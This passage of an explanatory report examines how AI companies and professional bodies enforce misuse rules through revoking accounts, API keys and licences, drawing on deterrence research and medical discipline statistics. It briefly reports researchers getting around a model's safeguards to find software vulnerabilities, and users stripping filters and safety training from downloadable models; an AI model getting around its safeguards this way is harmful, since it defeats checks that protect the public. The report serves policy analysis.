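# Enforcing AI misuse rules by revoking credentials and access

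## What can be revoked, and by whom

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or code on request. Its maker sets rules for its use, and some people break them by writing scam emails, forging documents, looking for ways into other people's computers, or giving its work to a court without checking it. They can lose access to the model. Professionals can also lose a credential, meaning a licence, certificate or membership showing that they are allowed or qualified to do certain work.

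Revocation means taking away a credential or access that someone already holds, because of what they did. A disciplinary body (a board, court or tribunal) can restrict or remove a professional's credential, such as a licence to practise law or medicine, and an AI company can close a user's account. Neither can exercise the other's power or remove a copy of a model from a private computer. Who can revoke what therefore depends a good deal on how the person got access to the model.

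### Routes to a model

Most people use AI through an account on a chat app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The company that runs the app can close the account. If the account comes with a job, the employer may also be able to cut off access. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace may be able to remove or suspend its users, so a law firm could cut off an associate without asking OpenAI.

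Programmers can use the same models from their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. API access normally requires a key, a secret string of characters that links each request to a paying account. The AI company can switch a key off. Anyone who gets hold of a key can use the model at the account holder's expense. In its May 2025 agreement with business customers, OpenAI forbids them to buy, sell or transfer keys.

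Many other people use a model through a product such as a tutoring app or customer-service bot, whose developer pays for API access and passes their requests along. The developer can suspend any of these end users. The AI company sees the developer's key, but may have no reliable way to tell end users apart unless the developer sends more information.

The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude to their customers. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for using Claude through Google's Vertex service, the customer contracts directly with Anthropic, so either Google or Anthropic can end the arrangement.

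The remaining way to get access to a model is to download its weights, the numbers fixed during training that it uses to turn a request into an answer. If anyone can download and run a model's weights, it is called an open-weight model. Its maker cannot withdraw access, because users don't need an account, a key or anyone's permission to keep running it.

### What counts as misuse

A usage policy sets out what people may use an AI company's models for. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the policy part of the user's contract with the company, so a person who breaks it breaches that contract but does not necessarily break any law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits a request to the company's services, whether through the app, the API, a cloud company, an authorised reseller or somebody else's product.

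Fraud is the clearest example, and here the companies' rules mostly repeat the criminal law. Anthropic bans the use of Claude for phishing, scams, extortion, fake identity documents or misrepresenting professional credentials. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on professional advice in effect make some uses of their models depend on a licence that an outside body grants and can revoke. Anthropic allows people to use Claude to advise an individual on a specific legal matter only if a qualified person reviews the output first and the individual is told that AI helped to produce it. The reviewer must hold a licence wherever the law requires one for the work. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes legal submissions without human review, or to offer tools that give others tailored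 advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

Other rules go well beyond the law. OpenAI bans political campaigning, and Anthropic bans erotic chats and sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that the cruelty rule took effect on 12 November 2026 and that Anthropic means it only for extreme cases. Anthropic may also tailor its restrictions by contract for certain government customers, and OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case. The same activity can therefore be misuse for one customer and authorised for another, and the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of the number of crimes.

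The penalties come in steps. Anthropic may warn a user, slow down or limit the service, suspend access or end it. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the guidelines for its Gemini API, sets out similar steps, from an email to temporary limits to suspension. For serious violations, Google may permanently close a person's access to the Gemini API and to other Google services, which for many people would be a much greater loss than a chatbot.

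### Four measures

| Measure | Who acts | What sets it off | What the person loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential revocation | A disciplinary body, or the association that issued the certificate | Professional misconduct, with or without AI | The licence, certificate or membership |
| API access revocation | The AI company or a cloud reseller | A breach by the developer or by the developer's end users | Use of the model from their own software |
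| Account termination | The AI company | A breach of the usage policy or other terms | The whole account, permanently |
| Know-your-customer checks (KYC) | The AI company or a reseller | An application for access, or a review during service | Nothing, unless they fail the check |

API access revocation can be limited to a single model. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who use its GPT-5 model, says that software sorts incoming requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. Account termination is broader and, unlike suspension, permanent. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that banned users can still log in to appeal, delete their account and, within limits, export data. Termination is also common. Anthropic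 banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking, establish who a customer is and how risky they are, both before and during service. They are mainly a condition of entry, and a customer can face them without having done anything wrong. For instance, individuals who want OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity access must meet requirements including identity verification and hardware security keys, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. This is an example of tiered access, in which a company gives riskier capabilities only to users who have passed further checks.

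Credentials also differ in legal force. A licence is legally required to do the work, so a lawyer who loses theirs commits an offence by continuing to appear for clients. Losing a voluntary certificate does not make the work illegal. ISC2, an association of computer-security specialists, can revoke a member's CISSP, its best-known certificate, for breaking its code of ethics. The former holder can still lawfully work in most security jobs, though some employers will object. This difference matters considerably for AI misuse because writing software and running a business on top of a model generally require no licence.

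### Withdrawing a model from everyone

Revocation applies to a particular person or organisation, but a company can also withdraw a model from all its users. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for dealing with models that turn out to be dangerous after release, lists the two separately. The list starts with blocking particular users, moves on to limits on the number of requests, features and kinds of use, and ends with shutting the model down.

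In June 2026 a US government order to cut off some users of two AI models led to a shutdown for all of them. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, with fewer safeguards. Three days later the government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) states that this included the company's own foreign employees. The order came from the Commerce Department, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity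 alarm* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic answered that weaker models already on the market could find the same ones.

Americans lost access to both Fable and Mythos even though the directive did not cover them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this happened because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, while the company was still working to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Mythos returned only for a set of US organisations that the government had approved.

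In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It advised businesses to trace every product and internal tool that might call the two models through an API, since those could fail too. No user lost access because of their own conduct, so this was a withdrawal rather than a revocation. It still bears on KYC, because Anthropic could have cut off only some of its customers if it had been able to check nationality. It also shows how completely a company controls a model it hosts, since Anthropic took Fable away from everyone on the day the letter arrived.

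### Three cases

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, receives several that do not exist, and files them in court. A disciplinary body can act whichever model the lawyer used, because the lawyer is licensed and named on the filing. The AI company is in a weaker position. A lawyer who filed the output unread has arguably broken OpenAI's rule on legal submissions. It is less clear that Anthropic's review requirement applies, because it covers advice and documents for an individual and exempts internal drafting and research. Either company would see a request for case law that looks like any other legal research, but not the lawyer's later failure to check the results. It could terminate the account in principle, but somebody would probably have to tell it about the filing. KYC checks would not have prevented this, since the user is a real lawyer doing legal work. OpenAI itself calls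 its rules "no substitute" for professional duties.

Suppose a software firm sells a writing assistant built on OpenAI's API, and a customer uses it to run a scam. Usually neither the firm nor the scammer has a licence to revoke, but the firm can close the scammer's account. If it does not, OpenAI's agreement makes the firm responsible for everything its end users do. OpenAI may ask the firm to suspend the scammer's account, and may suspend the account itself if the firm is slow. It may also suspend the firm.

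If a developer attaches a safety identifier to each request, typically a scrambled version of the end user's name or email address, OpenAI can block a scammer without blocking the developer's other users, though it cannot currently undo the block. If the developer doesn't use identifiers, OpenAI may revoke access for the entire organisation, at least under its rules for cybersecurity misuse. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the identifiers but does not require them. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also leaves it to the developer whether to pass on user IDs, and Anthropic bases its API warnings on violations across the developer's whole account. An honest firm's product can therefore stop working because of one customer's misuse, while the scammer may be able to register again with a new email address, which produces a new identifier.

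Know-your-customer (KYC) checks could help, but the intermediary deals with the customer. OpenAI now requires intermediaries to get prior approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, though firms that only build a model into their own products don't need approval.

The person who runs a downloaded model is the hardest to reach. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their plan because its restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. The maker cannot see what the user asks or rely on the safeguards it shipped. Clifford explains in *Preventing AI Misuse* that a user can often disable filters by changing a few lines of code, and that researchers reversed the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

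Makers attach terms of use to downloadable models, but Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that these would hold up in court. Software licences rely on copyright, which may not protect model weights, and terms bind only the people who agreed to them. By 2024 no maker had gone to court over such terms, even though people were openly breaking them by using image models to make fake sexual pictures of real people. California nevertheless requires revocation in some cases. Under its AI Transparency Act, a developer who learns that a licensee has disabled a model's ability to label its output must revoke the software licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the model. This ends the licensee's legal right to use the model but does not remove the file from their disk.

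Once someone has downloaded a model, misuse rules can still be enforced through the law or through any credential the person holds. Henderson and Lemley point to San Francisco's city attorney, who sued the operators of websites that misused open image models. A lawyer who files invented citations from a downloaded model risks losing their licence, just as they would if the citations came from ChatGPT. If someone runs the model on a rented server, the server's owner can cut off their access. But someone who runs it on their own computer and holds no credential has nothing that a disciplinary body or an AI company could revoke.

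If a sanction can reach the person, whether it prevents misuse also depends on how likely it is to follow the misuse, how much the person loses, and whether it lasts. A law licence takes years to earn, so losing it matters more than losing a chat account, which takes minutes to open. The sanction doesn't last if the person can soon return to work under another job title or to the model under another name.

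## How losing a credential or access could prevent misuse

If a disciplinary body suspends a lawyer for filing precedents that a chatbot invented, other lawyers may hear about it and start checking their citations for fear of the same sanction. Criminologists call this general deterrence. The suspended lawyer may also take more care after coming back, for fear of a second suspension, which is specific deterrence. While the suspension lasts, the lawyer cannot file anything in court, which is incapacitation and works regardless of what the lawyer fears or wants.

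In a review of research on prison, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving sorts such effects into "before", "during" and "after". General deterrence has to work before the misconduct. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, Nagin points out that specific deterrence and incapacitation come into play only once general deterrence has failed. Nagin also doubts that being punished does much to deter people from reoffending. Compared with sanctions such as probation, prison seems to have no effect on reoffending or to increase it slightly. Losing a licence is very different from going to prison, but the finding is a reason not to assume that specific deterrence works.

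A revocation can also show people that a rule exists and that others take it seriously. Some will then comply because they accept the rule, without weighing the penalty. *Improving Regulatory Compliance* (Braithwaite, 1993), a paper for the OECD, treats persuasion as a separate purpose of enforcement and warns that it can backfire. A long sentence for a marijuana user, for example, may leave other users resentful and no more convinced that the drug is harmful. People also need to hear about a revocation for it to influence them. Disciplinary bodies often publish their decisions with the professional's name and the reasons, but when a chat account is closed, normally only the user finds out.

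*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) treats cutting off users who break the terms of service as a limit on what people are able to do, like content filters. It lists sanctions that discourage misuse in a separate category, responses to harm. In this scheme, closing an account is therefore mainly a form of incapacitation.

### Displacement

Revocation achieves little if the misconduct moves elsewhere, a shift criminologists call displacement. A scammer who loses a ChatGPT account can open one with another company or download an open-weight model.

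Displacement is not inevitable, at least for street crime. The evidence comes from hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols on the few places where most crime happens. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. In one randomised experiment, hot spots with roughly doubled patrols had 6% to 13% fewer crime calls. Nagin reports that seven of nine evaluations found significant reductions in crime. The evaluators found no material displacement to surrounding streets, and in some cases crime fell there too.

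This may not carry over to AI. A robber who leaves a familiar corner has to find another place with suitable victims and few police, but someone banned from one chatbot can quickly open another. The effect of a ban depends largely on how good the substitute is. A ban can deprive someone of a capability that only one company's model has, but it barely hinders someone who just needs fluent phishing emails. Restricting something harder to replace may work better. Anderljung and Hazell point out that an AI-run influence campaign also needs social media accounts that look authentic, so platforms could ask for identification or charge a small fee.

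### Weighing the penalty against the gain

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an economics paper first published in 1968, treats breaking the law as a choice people make when they expect it to leave them better off than spending their time and resources on something else.

For someone who is indifferent to risk, this reduces to a simple condition. Let b be the gain from misuse, over and above the person's best alternative. Let p be the chance that someone catches and sanctions them, and c the loss if that happens. The person refrains when

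p × c > b

Becker's more general version gives the expected utility of an offence as p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U is how much the person values a given income. If each extra dollar is worth the same to them, this simplifies to Y − p·f, the income minus the expected punishment. Replacing f with c, and counting only the part of Y that the person could not have made otherwise as b, gives the condition above.

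The same sanction can be much more severe for one person than for another. Becker counts lost earnings as part of the cost of prison, so a given sentence costs more for someone who could have earned more outside. Similarly, a mid-career surgeon would lose more from having a licence revoked than a surgeon who retires next month.

On this arithmetic, doubling the chance of punishment deters crime exactly as much as doubling the punishment. Becker concluded that, because catching people costs money, a government dealing with offenders who are indifferent to risk would do best to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely harshly. But he also noted a common view among judges, backed by early American crime data, that the chance of conviction matters more than the size of the penalty. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like taking risks.

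### Certainty, severity and speed

Later research mostly supports the judges. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed the economics literature, focusing on the previous twenty years. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legitimate jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

Nagin, who reached a similar view in an influential 2013 review, singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In one, California's "three strikes" law threatened people with two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for another. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a comparable group with one such conviction. In another, longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies of young people reaching the age at which adult courts take over and penalties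 rise sharply found no convincing evidence that they offended less. In the fifth, a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines.

Nagin concludes that a modest penalty can deter, but that adding years to an already long prison sentence adds little deterrence. If professional discipline works the same way, a likely six-month suspension could deter more than a remote risk of losing the licence permanently. The prison studies don't directly show this, though.

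The evidence that certainty deters comes largely from policing. During terror alerts in Washington, D.C., when police presence reportedly rose by half, crime around the National Mall fell. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. The Danish case matters here because much AI misuse is fraud, which people can commit whether or not police are on patrol.

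Nagin's conclusion is also narrower than the claim that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Punishment requires prosecution, conviction and a sanction after someone is caught, but the evidence is almost entirely about the chance of getting caught. One reason may be that arrest alone can bring censure from family and friends and a loss of social and economic standing, whatever the court later decides. A professional under investigation faces similar risks, but a scammer using a false name does not.

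Nagin thinks that police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose presence stops it from happening, and finds only limited evidence that arrests after a crime deter anyone. Disbarment and account termination also come after the misuse. The closest equivalent to a sentinel is probably a filter that blocks the request.

Researchers have studied the speed of punishment much less, partly because it is hard to measure. Its effect on deterrence is unclear even in theory, because although anyone would rather pay a fine later, some people would rather get other punishments over with.

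In *Comprehensive Deterrence Theory*, Mears and Stafford (2025) object that researchers tend to study the certainty, severity and speed of punishment one at a time, although these affect one another. They think nobody has yet systematically answered the basic question of when legal punishment deters. Their theory covers punishment by the state and leaves out informal penalties from bodies such as schools. An AI company that closes an account is not the state, so applying any of this research to it means arguing by analogy.

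### People who do not calculate

Becker's theory requires only that people respond to costs and benefits, not that they have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly. This is his reply to the objection that many offenders do not work anything out. But people can respond only to the costs they know about. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, says that tougher penalties fail partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for particular crimes. Tyler (2024) reviews research on perceived risk and finds that perceived risk often differs greatly from actual risk and influences behaviour more. The p in Becker's condition is therefore better read as the chance that people believe they face.

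Some businesses comply with the law more than the deterrence model predicts, and others comply less. Braithwaite describes executives who tell their staff to obey the law whatever it costs, and apparently mean it. At the other extreme, a mine owner chases a safety inspector off the property with a gun. A bigger penalty probably wouldn't change how either of them behaves.

Much AI misuse is careless rather than deliberate. Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse excludes incompetent use, so it would leave out most lawyers who file precedents invented by chatbots. These lawyers usually don't know that the cases are fake, so they don't weigh the gain from deceiving a court against the loss of a licence. But they do choose whether to check the cases. Not checking saves perhaps an hour, and even a small expected penalty could outweigh that if the lawyer knows that chatbots invent cases.

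### A licence and an account compared

Invented numbers can illustrate Becker's condition. If a lawyer's licence is worth $2 million in future earnings and a particular piece of misconduct carries a 1% chance of losing it, the expected cost is 0.01 × $2 million, or $20,000. If a scammer has a 90% chance of losing an AI account that would cost $20 to replace, the expected cost is 0.9 × $20, or $18.

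The scammer is 90 times as likely as the lawyer to face a sanction, but the lawyer's expected loss is over 1,100 times as large. Better detection cannot close this gap, because even a scammer who was certain to be caught would expect to lose only $20. To match the lawyer's expected loss of $20,000 at a 90% chance of detection, the scammer would have to lose about $22,000 with the account. Some customers do have that much at stake. For example, a software firm whose only product runs on one company's API could lose its whole revenue. For an ordinary user to lose that much, the company would have to make a replacement account much harder to get.

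A 1% chance of losing a $2 million licence has an expected cost of $20,000, but a lawyer who has never heard of anyone losing a licence over AI may treat that chance as zero and so expect no cost. The penalty is also capped, because a disciplinary body can take away a licence only once. At 1%, the threat of losing the licence cannot deter misconduct that brings in more than $20,000.

Braithwaite describes the same problem in business regulation, where the legal scholar John Coffee named it the deterrence trap. If a kind of stock market manipulation earned $10 million on average and regulators could prove it one time in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it, which might bankrupt the firm and put its workers out of work. In such cases, Braithwaite proposes incapacitating the offender instead of relying on deterrence, for instance by threatening to withdraw the firm's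 licence unless it sells the business to another operator.

### How long a ban keeps someone out

Incapacitation can work even on people who do not fear losing access, but only if the exclusion lasts. Suppose an AI company takes d days to detect a misuser and close the account, and the misuser takes r days to get back in under another name. If this keeps happening, each round lasts r + d days and the misuser is locked out for r of them, so the share of time blocked is r/(r + d).

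With d = 10 and r = 1, again invented numbers, the user is without access for 1/11 of the time, or about 9%. The user has access for the other 91%, even though the company catches them every time. At $20 for each new account, this costs the user about $55 a month.

| Days until the user returns (r) | Time blocked if detection takes 10 days | Time blocked if detection takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
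| 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 30 | 75% | 97% |
| 90 | 90% | 99% |

The blocked share depends only on the ratio of r, the time the user is kept out, to d, the time detection takes. If detection takes ten days and the user is kept out for one, the blocked share is 9%. Keeping the user out for ten days raises it to 50%, and so does cutting detection time to one day instead. For incapacitation, detection speed therefore matters as much as the length of exclusion, though its effect on deterrence may be uncertain.

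The formula overstates how much misuse bans prevent. A user with a spare account can return at once, so r is zero and the ban blocks nothing. Users may also learn from each ban how to avoid detection for longer, which raises d. The formula also assumes that misuse is steady. If someone needs the model for only one afternoon, a ban ten days later prevents none of the harm, however long the ban lasts.

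Displacement reduces the benefit further. If r is 30 days and d is 10, the company blocks the user 75% of the time. But if the user spends 60% of the blocked time on another company's model, the ban stops misuse for only 30% of the total time.

The same calculation applies to professionals. Suppose a disciplinary body takes two years to suspend a doctor who misbehaves throughout, and the suspension lasts six months. If the doctor then carries on as before, the suspension blocks 20% of the misconduct. Permanent removal would raise that share towards 100%, as long as the doctor cannot practise somewhere else.

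### Warnings before removal

Disciplinary bodies and AI companies can start with measures milder than removal. The best-known argument for starting gently is Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book on how governments should deal with business, which presents enforcement as a pyramid. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), regulators first explain the rule and try to persuade, then send warning letters or impose civil penalties, and turn to criminal penalties or licence revocation only at the top. They use the lower steps most, because those are cheaper and less coercive, and move up when those steps fail.

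The main case for warnings is that many people who break a rule have misunderstood it. Braithwaite cites a review of tax audits of Australia's 100 biggest companies, which found that most non-compliance came from different readings of unclear law. The authorities had prosecuted only one case of evasion. AI companies' rules can be misunderstood too, especially where what they allow depends on the customer. For an honest customer, a warning may solve the problem with almost no burden.

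Research that Braithwaite draws on found that whether people accept a decision depends much more on whether they think the procedure was fair than on whether they won. Mears and Stafford discuss what the criminologist Lawrence Sherman called defiance, in which people who regard an authority as illegitimate may respond to punishment by offending more. An unexplained ban, particularly a mistaken one, seems likely to provoke defiance.

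Warnings also save effort for harder cases. The Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a foundation for justice* argues that deterring people who are only mildly tempted lets authorities focus scarce resources on the serious and persistent offenders whom deterrence does not stop.

There is better evidence for combining measures than for using them in any particular order. In *What Works*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant deterrent effect. Regulatory policies, such as inspections, had a significant deterrent effect on companies, though not consistently. Combinations of measures consistently reduced offending by both individuals and companies. This fits responsive regulation, but it does not establish that the warning should come first.

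A warning mostly helps a deliberate misuser, who learns that the company has noticed and gets time to finish the job or prepare another account. A warning period lengthens d in the formula. If a company detects misuse after 10 days but waits another seven before acting, and the user then stays out for 30, the blocked share falls from 75% to 64%. For fraud or anything more dangerous, immediate removal makes more sense.

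The effect of a warning also depends on the penalty that could follow it. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) describes taxpayers as generally complying with persuasion and education, but knowing that the tax authority could use coercion. A doctor who gets a warning letter knows that the same body can end their career, and a firm built on one company's API knows it could lose its product. Someone with a $20 throwaway account has no such reason to take the warning seriously.

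## How often professional bodies punish misconduct, and how severely

The threat of losing a licence can deter misconduct only if professionals believe they could lose theirs. The best evidence on how often this happens is about doctors, because researchers have studied disciplinary action against them more than against any other profession. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024) estimates that about 30 million Americans, a fifth of the workforce, hold a licence that a state board can take away. Roughly two-thirds of them work in health care.

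### From complaint to sanction in the United States

Each US state licenses doctors through a medical board, and practising doctors hold most of the seats on nearly all the boards. A case normally starts with a complaint, which anyone can file. A consulting doctor advises whether the complaint describes improper practice. If it does, investigators collect patient records, interview witnesses and subpoena documents. Another doctor, or a panel made up mostly of doctors, then decides whether the case should continue. The board's lawyer can end the matter with a private letter of warning or bring formal charges.

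After formal charges, the two sides try to negotiate a sanction, which the board has to approve. If they fail, the case goes to a trial-like hearing in which the board or a few of its members act as both judge and jury. In some states an administrative judge hears the case first, but the board still makes the final decision. The doctor can appeal to a court, which may overturn the sanction but cannot make it harsher.

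US law treats a professional licence as the holder's property, so a board must give the holder notice of the charges and a chance to answer them at a hearing before revoking or restricting the licence. If patients are in immediate danger, most boards can suspend the licence at once and hold the hearing later.

In *About Physician Discipline*, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) lists the sanctions its member boards can impose. A board can order a doctor to take a course, impose a fine, or issue a reprimand. It can put the doctor on probation, which means practising under monitoring, or restrict the licence, for example by removing the right to prescribe. It can also suspend or revoke the licence, and some doctors surrender theirs while under investigation. A serious sanction here means one that stops the doctor from practising, temporarily or permanently.

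Boards have wide discretion over which penalty to impose. In 2014, after a doctor named Michael Lapaglia pleaded no contest to charges of dealing drugs from his home, the Tennessee medical board put him on probation and barred him from prescribing controlled drugs. While on probation, he sold prescriptions in another doctor's name for $300 in cash. He pleaded guilty to two federal felonies, and the board suspended him.

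At Lapaglia's hearing in July 2019, the panel member who led the deliberations was on his second day in the job. He had received two hours of orientation and no copy of the rules. He told the panel he had seen someone with "a good heart", and the board returned Lapaglia's licence with fewer restrictions than before.

### An independent tribunal in the United Kingdom

The UK's General Medical Council (GMC), which keeps the register of doctors, used to work much like an American medical board. That changed after the case of Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered hundreds of his patients. The GMC removed him from the register only after a court had sentenced him to life in prison. A public inquiry concluded that wherever the GMC had discretion, it had put fairness to doctors above protecting patients.

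The GMC still investigates complaints, but a separate body, the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service (MPTS), now decides the serious ones. Two GMC case examiners, at most one of whom is a doctor, must agree whether to close a case, issue a warning, agree a change in practice with the doctor, or send the case to a tribunal. Once a case goes to a tribunal, the doctor cannot negotiate a private settlement. The tribunal usually consists of a lawyer, a doctor and a lay person, all paid and trained for the work.

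The tribunal decides in three stages. It first considers whether the misconduct more likely than not took place. It then considers whether the doctor's fitness to practise is currently impaired, which covers danger to patients and damage to the profession's reputation. At this stage, retraining or treatment since the misconduct counts only as evidence that the doctor is fit now. Finally, the tribunal chooses a sanction with the future in mind. It can issue a warning, set conditions, suspend the doctor for up to a year, or erase the doctor from the register, which is in effect permanent.

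Published guidance recommends sanctions for particular kinds of misconduct, and a court may overturn a decision that ignores it. A watchdog, the Professional Standards Authority, reviews every decision and can appeal against any it considers too lenient. American courts can change a medical board's decision only in the doctor's favour.

Allensworth and Gallagher compare Lapaglia's case with that of Katie McAllister, a doctor who gave a friend an opioid painkiller and a sedative in May 2015. The friend died that night of a suspected overdose. The MPTS immediately issued an interim order barring McAllister from practising. A criminal court acquitted her of homicide but convicted her of drug offences, and in 2017 a tribunal suspended her. The GMC then learned that she had supplied more drugs than the first tribunal knew about, and a second tribunal erased her from the register in 2020. The process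 took more than five years, but the interim order kept her from treating patients during the criminal case.

### Tennessee and the UK compared

To see whether the two cases were typical, Allensworth and Gallagher read 264 decisions by the Tennessee board from 2016 to 2020 and 218 UK tribunal decisions from 2019 and 2020. They sorted the cases by type of misconduct, such as fraud, improper prescribing or sexual misconduct, and a case could fall under more than one. They classed courses, fines, reprimands and probation as modest penalties, and suspension, revocation, voluntary surrender and retirement as severe, because those four stop the doctor from practising.

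| | Tennessee | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Serious sanction, all cases read | 149 of 264 (56%) | 192 of 218 (88%) |
| Serious sanction, sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
| Serious sanction, fraud | 63% | 89% |
| Hearings ending in revocation or erasure, 2016–2020 | 18 of 378 (4.8%) | 295 of 1,071 (27.5%) |
| Doctors who received a serious sanction in 2018 | 1 in 535 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Serious sanctions per 100 complaints, 2018 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

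If the two bodies were equally severe, a gap as large as 56% against 88% would arise by chance less than once in 2,000 times. The gap for sexual misconduct is less certain because it is based on 50 cases across both countries. Tennessee was harsher only towards doctors who misused drugs or alcohol themselves, but that difference could easily be due to chance, as there were just 15 such cases.

The method probably makes Tennessee look stricter than it is. A doctor who retires under investigation counts the same as one whom a tribunal strikes off the register after a public hearing. Doctors whose licenses are revoked in the United States can also usually apply again.

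However, the UK figure covers only cases that two examiners had already judged serious enough for a tribunal. Tennessee's includes minor matters that ended in an agreed reprimand, which might never have reached a tribunal in the UK. Some of the gap therefore reflects how cases are sorted beforehand. Comparing only fraud cases reduces this problem but does not remove it, because fraud ranges from padded bills to forged prescriptions. Many of the Tennessee cases also involved improper prescribing, which was rare in the UK cases.

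The ranking reverses for the share of all doctors who receive a serious sanction. In 2018, that share was about 0.19% in Tennessee and about 0.08% in the UK. (These percentages follow from the numbers in the article's footnote, though its main text gives figures ten times lower.) Allensworth and Gallagher suspect that Tennessee has more misconduct because American doctors can profit from selling prescriptions or performing unnecessary surgery. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody knows the true rate in either place.

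They also acknowledge that a harsher result does not prove that a system works better. Showing that the UK system is safer would require comparing harm to patients, and these data cover only what happened to doctors.

Tennessee seems fairly typical of the United States. In the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of actions against health workers, 39% of the penalties that state medical boards imposed in 2019 and 2020 were severe, compared with 32% for Tennessee alone. Allensworth and Gallagher contrast the 39% with the UK's 88%. But when they read Tennessee's files themselves, they found that 56% of penalties were severe, not 32%, so reading every state's files might also raise the national figure.

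### Where complaints drop out

Most complaints never lead to a charge. The Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) reports 9,707 complaints against doctors in the year to June 2025. Staff sent 1,012 complaints to investigators, and the board referred 445 investigated cases, or about one for every 22 complaints received, to the state's Attorney General, whose lawyers bring the charges.

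Staff closed another 7,584 complaints that year at the first step, some of them left over from the year before. The board had no jurisdiction over 1,586 of these, and staff found no violation in 1,489. But they closed 1,601 for insufficient evidence and 1,439 because the complainant did not respond, and some of the cases in these last two groups may well have involved misconduct.

Two figures often used to illustrate how rarely American boards act come from a state audit of a single board, Georgia's. Allensworth and Gallagher rely on that audit for their statement that only about 2% of complaints against doctors end in public discipline, and for the estimate that boards take eight private actions for every public one.

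A 2007 report by Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long criticised medical boards, said that a doctor with ten malpractice payouts has only a 33% chance of facing board discipline. A study of Illinois doctors put the figure at 31% for those with five or more payouts. The Federation of State Medical Boards objects that payouts are an unreliable sign of misconduct, because they vary with a doctor's specialty and patients, and because insurers sometimes settle without consulting the doctor. A single payout is therefore weak evidence of misconduct, though ten are stronger evidence.

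The third figure, an average of 434 days to resolve a case in Florida, comes from a 2013 *Florida Times-Union* investigation. With that delay, a six-month suspension would prevent only about 30% of the misconduct by a doctor who never reforms. Serious cases can take longer. The Tennessee board took three years to act against a doctor whose prescribing had probably led to five fatal overdoses in one year, and he kept a clean licence in the meantime.

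The share of complaints that end in discipline can understate the risk to a guilty professional, because many complaints are groundless. It can also greatly overstate that risk, because many offences never lead to a complaint. In a hypothetical example, 2% of complaints end in public discipline, half of all complaints are justified, and no groundless complaint succeeds. A justified complaint then has a 4% chance of ending in public discipline. If only one offence in ten leads to a complaint, the chance of public discipline for an offence is 0.4%.

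Complaint rates also differ by race. According to Law360's *The Bar's Unasked Question About Race and Atty Discipline*, 46% of Black lawyers in one study had at least one complaint against them between 1990 and 2009, compared with 32% of white lawyers. The study could not establish why. A rise in complaints against a group may therefore be due more to who files complaints than to the group's conduct.

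### The newest national figures for doctors

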